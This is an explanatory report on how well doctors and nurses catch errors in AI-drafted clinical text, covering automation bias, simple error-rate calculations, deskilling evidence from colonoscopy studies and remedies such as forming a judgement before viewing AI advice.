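Medical Economics describes a study in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and all but one sent at least one faulty reply.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Hospitals can easily count edits and may wrongly take them as proof of careful checking. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI-drafted notes before signing them, but that doesn't show how many errors they missed.

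The evidence on dictated notes is more favourable. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors may be easier to find when they are so common, and a garbled word is easier to spot than a missing symptom. But clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

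There seems to be no equivalent test of how many errors nurses catch. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* records the corrections nurses made to AI-drafted information for bladder cancer patients. Nurses found that 39 of 188 drafts gave too little advice on when to seek help and 26 left out warning signs. These corrections are useful, but they don't show how many errors the nurses missed.

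In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, some nurses described checking a chatbot's answers only after patients had seen them. They read through the conversations and corrected what the chatbot had said. One worried about what would happen "if we forget to check afterwards". A nurse who finds an error this way still has to reach the patient before the patient acts on it.

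### How AI's errors and nurses' errors combine

The number of AI mistakes that affect care depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the nurse notices:

uncaught errors = AI's error rate × share of errors the nurse misses

Suppose an AI tool makes four recommendations per patient per shift and 10% of them are wrong. A nurse with five patients has 40 minutes to check 20 recommendations. If a careful two-minute check catches 90% of errors, she misses one error per 100 recommendations.

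Her hospital then gives her seven patients, with 28 recommendations to check. If she still has 40 minutes, she can check 20 carefully and glance at the other eight. If a glance catches 20% of errors, she catches 70% of all errors. But the two extra patients also need washing, medicines and conversation. If that leaves her only 20 minutes for checking, she can check ten carefully and glance at 18, and she catches 45%.

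| AI's error rate | Uncaught errors per 1,000 if she catches 90% | If she catches 70% | If she catches 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| 5% | 5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The higher workload increases uncaught errors from 10 to 55 per 1,000. To make up for it, the hospital would need software that was wrong less than 2% of the time instead of 10%.

Better software can also make nurses less careful. Tajima cites experiments in which people agreed with an AI about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 5% but the nurse then caught only 70% of errors instead of 90%, she would miss 15 errors per 1,000 outputs, up from 10. The increase in agreement was modest, so this may not happen, but a hospital shouldn't assume that nurses will check a better tool just as carefully.

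A hospital also cannot work out how often the AI and the nurse will both be wrong by multiplying their separate error rates. If each is wrong 10% of the time when working alone, both would be wrong 1% of the time only if their mistakes were independent. The Ohio State experiment shows that the AI's mistakes influence the nurse, and both may also rely on the same faulty entry in the chart.

Nurses can also introduce errors by rejecting good advice. Suppose participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment used a tool that was right 90% of the time, and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. For every 1,000 recommendations, they would accept 50 wrong ones and reject about 148 right ones, making 198 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they accepted everything. At those rates, review would improve decisions only if the AI was wrong at least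 a quarter of the time. However, they would probably reject less advice from a better tool, and rejecting good advice may do no harm if it only leads to another blood pressure reading.

Tajima uses a similar calculation to estimate how accurate AI must be for nurses to use it safely. For novices facing complex tasks, he finds the AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%. But his model assumes that novices follow the AI about 94% of the time and are always right when they don't, so the threshold mostly follows from those assumptions. He based part of the model on how members of the public predicted the results of speed dates. A hospital would do better to measure how often its own nurses follow bad advice.

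### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

Nurses' ability to check AI also depends on keeping skills that they may use less once they have AI. Deskilling can mean that an experienced nurse loses a skill or that a new nurse never acquires it. Nurses may also keep a skill that their job no longer uses.

The closest clinical evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn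 into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training doesn't explain this. One possible explanation is that people stop searching the whole picture when they expect software to point things out. Zhou cites a separate study in which viewers moved their eyes less across colonoscopy videos when using AI.

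The study was observational, though, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Zhou points out that it isn't clear how the centres chose which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, so any loss of skill may have mostly affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

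A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after it was gone, with three of them getting better and three getting worse.

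This result is reassuring but doesn't disprove the Polish one. The trial's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once people no longer have AI. If so, the danger would be greatest when a system that staff use every day suddenly fails.

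In a study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI held steady over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the study "a reassuring signal". But doctors also improve with experience over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

Nobody seems to have measured whether nurses lose skills after using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, Marc Benoy, chief nursing informatics officer at Summa Health in Ohio, warns that AI can "quietly reshape how nurses think, act and care". He may be right, but this is an opinion. The colonoscopy results may not apply to nurses, because a doctor doing a colonoscopy searches a picture for one kind of object, while a nurse on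 a ward combines what she sees, hears and smells over a whole shift.

### What new nurses may not learn

A new nurse who is still building her skills may improve while using AI but learn less than she would have without it. Suppose she recognizes 40% of deteriorating patients when she starts and 50% after a year with AI, but would have reached 70% without it. Comparing her ability before and after would show only the improvement. To find out whether AI held her back, researchers would need to compare her with similar nurses who learned without it.

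In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 39.5% while they used it. Once the AI was removed, they were no better at finding polyps than before they had it, after adjustment for differences between patients. This result is hard to interpret because AI may have stopped them learning from another year's practice, or they may already have reached the level where practice adds little. Some of them also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14.

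*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomized trials and also found that AI helped beginners while they used it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

New nurses may have the most to lose when AI does their writing. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026) argue in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* that writing a note makes trainee doctors organize their findings and notice what they don't know. Much the same is probably true of nurses who write care plans. A student who has to explain why a patient needs turning every two hours may realize that she hasn't checked his heels for pressure sores. If software writes the plan, she can sign it without noticing this. But many chart entries are only numbers, such as blood pressure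 readings, and a student who has already typed many of them would lose little if software entered the rest.

### When the job no longer uses the skill

*Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes Swedish nurses who moved from assessing patients by phone to assessing them by text. They could no longer use what the researchers called the "clinical ear", the ability to judge urgency from a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation, because text messages carry no sound. The nurses presumably still had this skill when they switched.

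More training wouldn't solve this, because nurses need a reason and a chance to use the skill. For example, a clinic could have nurses phone patients whose messages were unclear. Otherwise, nurses will eventually get less practice at listening, and those who join later may never learn it.

### AI as a teacher

Optimists about AI point out that nurses will also gain skills. *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* reports that the emergency nurses it studied thought they would need to judge whether AI output fitted the patient, operate smart devices and protect data. Judging AI output takes much of the same clinical knowledge as doing the task without AI, so a nurse who has never learned to assess wounds can't recognize a wrong wound assessment.

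AI could help nursing students learn. *The application of artificial intelligence in the context of person-centred care* describes a study in which AI classified the most difficult pressure injuries better than an experienced nurse, while the nurse did better on stages 2 and 3. A student could classify each injury herself, compare her answer with the AI's and ask a senior nurse about any disagreement. Nursing experts consulted by the University of Minnesota also saw value in AI-assisted simulations, where students can make mistakes without hurting anyone.

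AI note-taking might even make experienced nurses' thinking easier to learn from, because they have to say their findings aloud. Shafazand and colleagues suggest that students who don't have to take notes could pay more attention to their teachers' reasoning. (One of the three is affiliated with Suki.AI, which sells AI note-taking software.) But nurses only have to state their findings for the software, not explain them. A student who hears "dressing dry, pain four out of ten" learns what to record, but would learn more from "his pain has doubled since breakfast and I don't know why", which a nurse may not want to say in front of the patient. Nobody seems to have tested whether students learn more from nurses who narrate their work.

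### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this worked in a randomized experiment with trainee teachers. Research in health care hints at the same effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants read each image before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by only 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, compared with 37 to 60 points in the mammogram study. The pathology experiment also asked for a first opinion, and found that wrong advice overturned a correct one 7% of the time. The tasks were too different to prove that judging first made the difference.

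Judging before seeing the AI's assessment takes time, so it wouldn't make sense for every chart entry. It suits a few important decisions, such as whether a patient is getting worse. A hospital could ask nurses to record how concerned they are after handover, before the screen shows them a coloured icon.

Another remedy is for the software to give no prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found in an experiment that this reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but led clinicians to miss more patients who had the condition. That is a serious drawback for patient surveillance, where a missed case can be far worse than a false alarm. A nurse may take the absence of a warning to mean that the patient is safe, so the screen should at least show that the software had too little confidence to make a prediction.

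Telling people when the AI was wrong may not be enough to stop them from accepting its mistakes. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment got feedback after every case and lost points for accepting bad advice. They still accepted wrong recommendations 50% of the time overall, compared with 41% for the first one they saw. The cases differed, so these rates don't rule out a small benefit from the feedback.

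Regular practice without AI is a common proposal for maintaining skills. University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* says that clinicians who supervise AI need training and exposure to maintain their skills, and Shafazand and colleagues want trainees to see some patients without it. This is sensible but may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study were already doing many colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those colonoscopies fell. Clinicians may also need feedback on what they missed, or longer breaks from the software.

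Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, using AI predictions that range from very good to very bad. For AI-drafted notes, a hospital could do this fairly cheaply by giving its nurses fictional drafts with known errors and counting how many they catch. It could repeat the test a year later with both new and experienced nurses, and run it at the end of a night shift and on a quiet morning.
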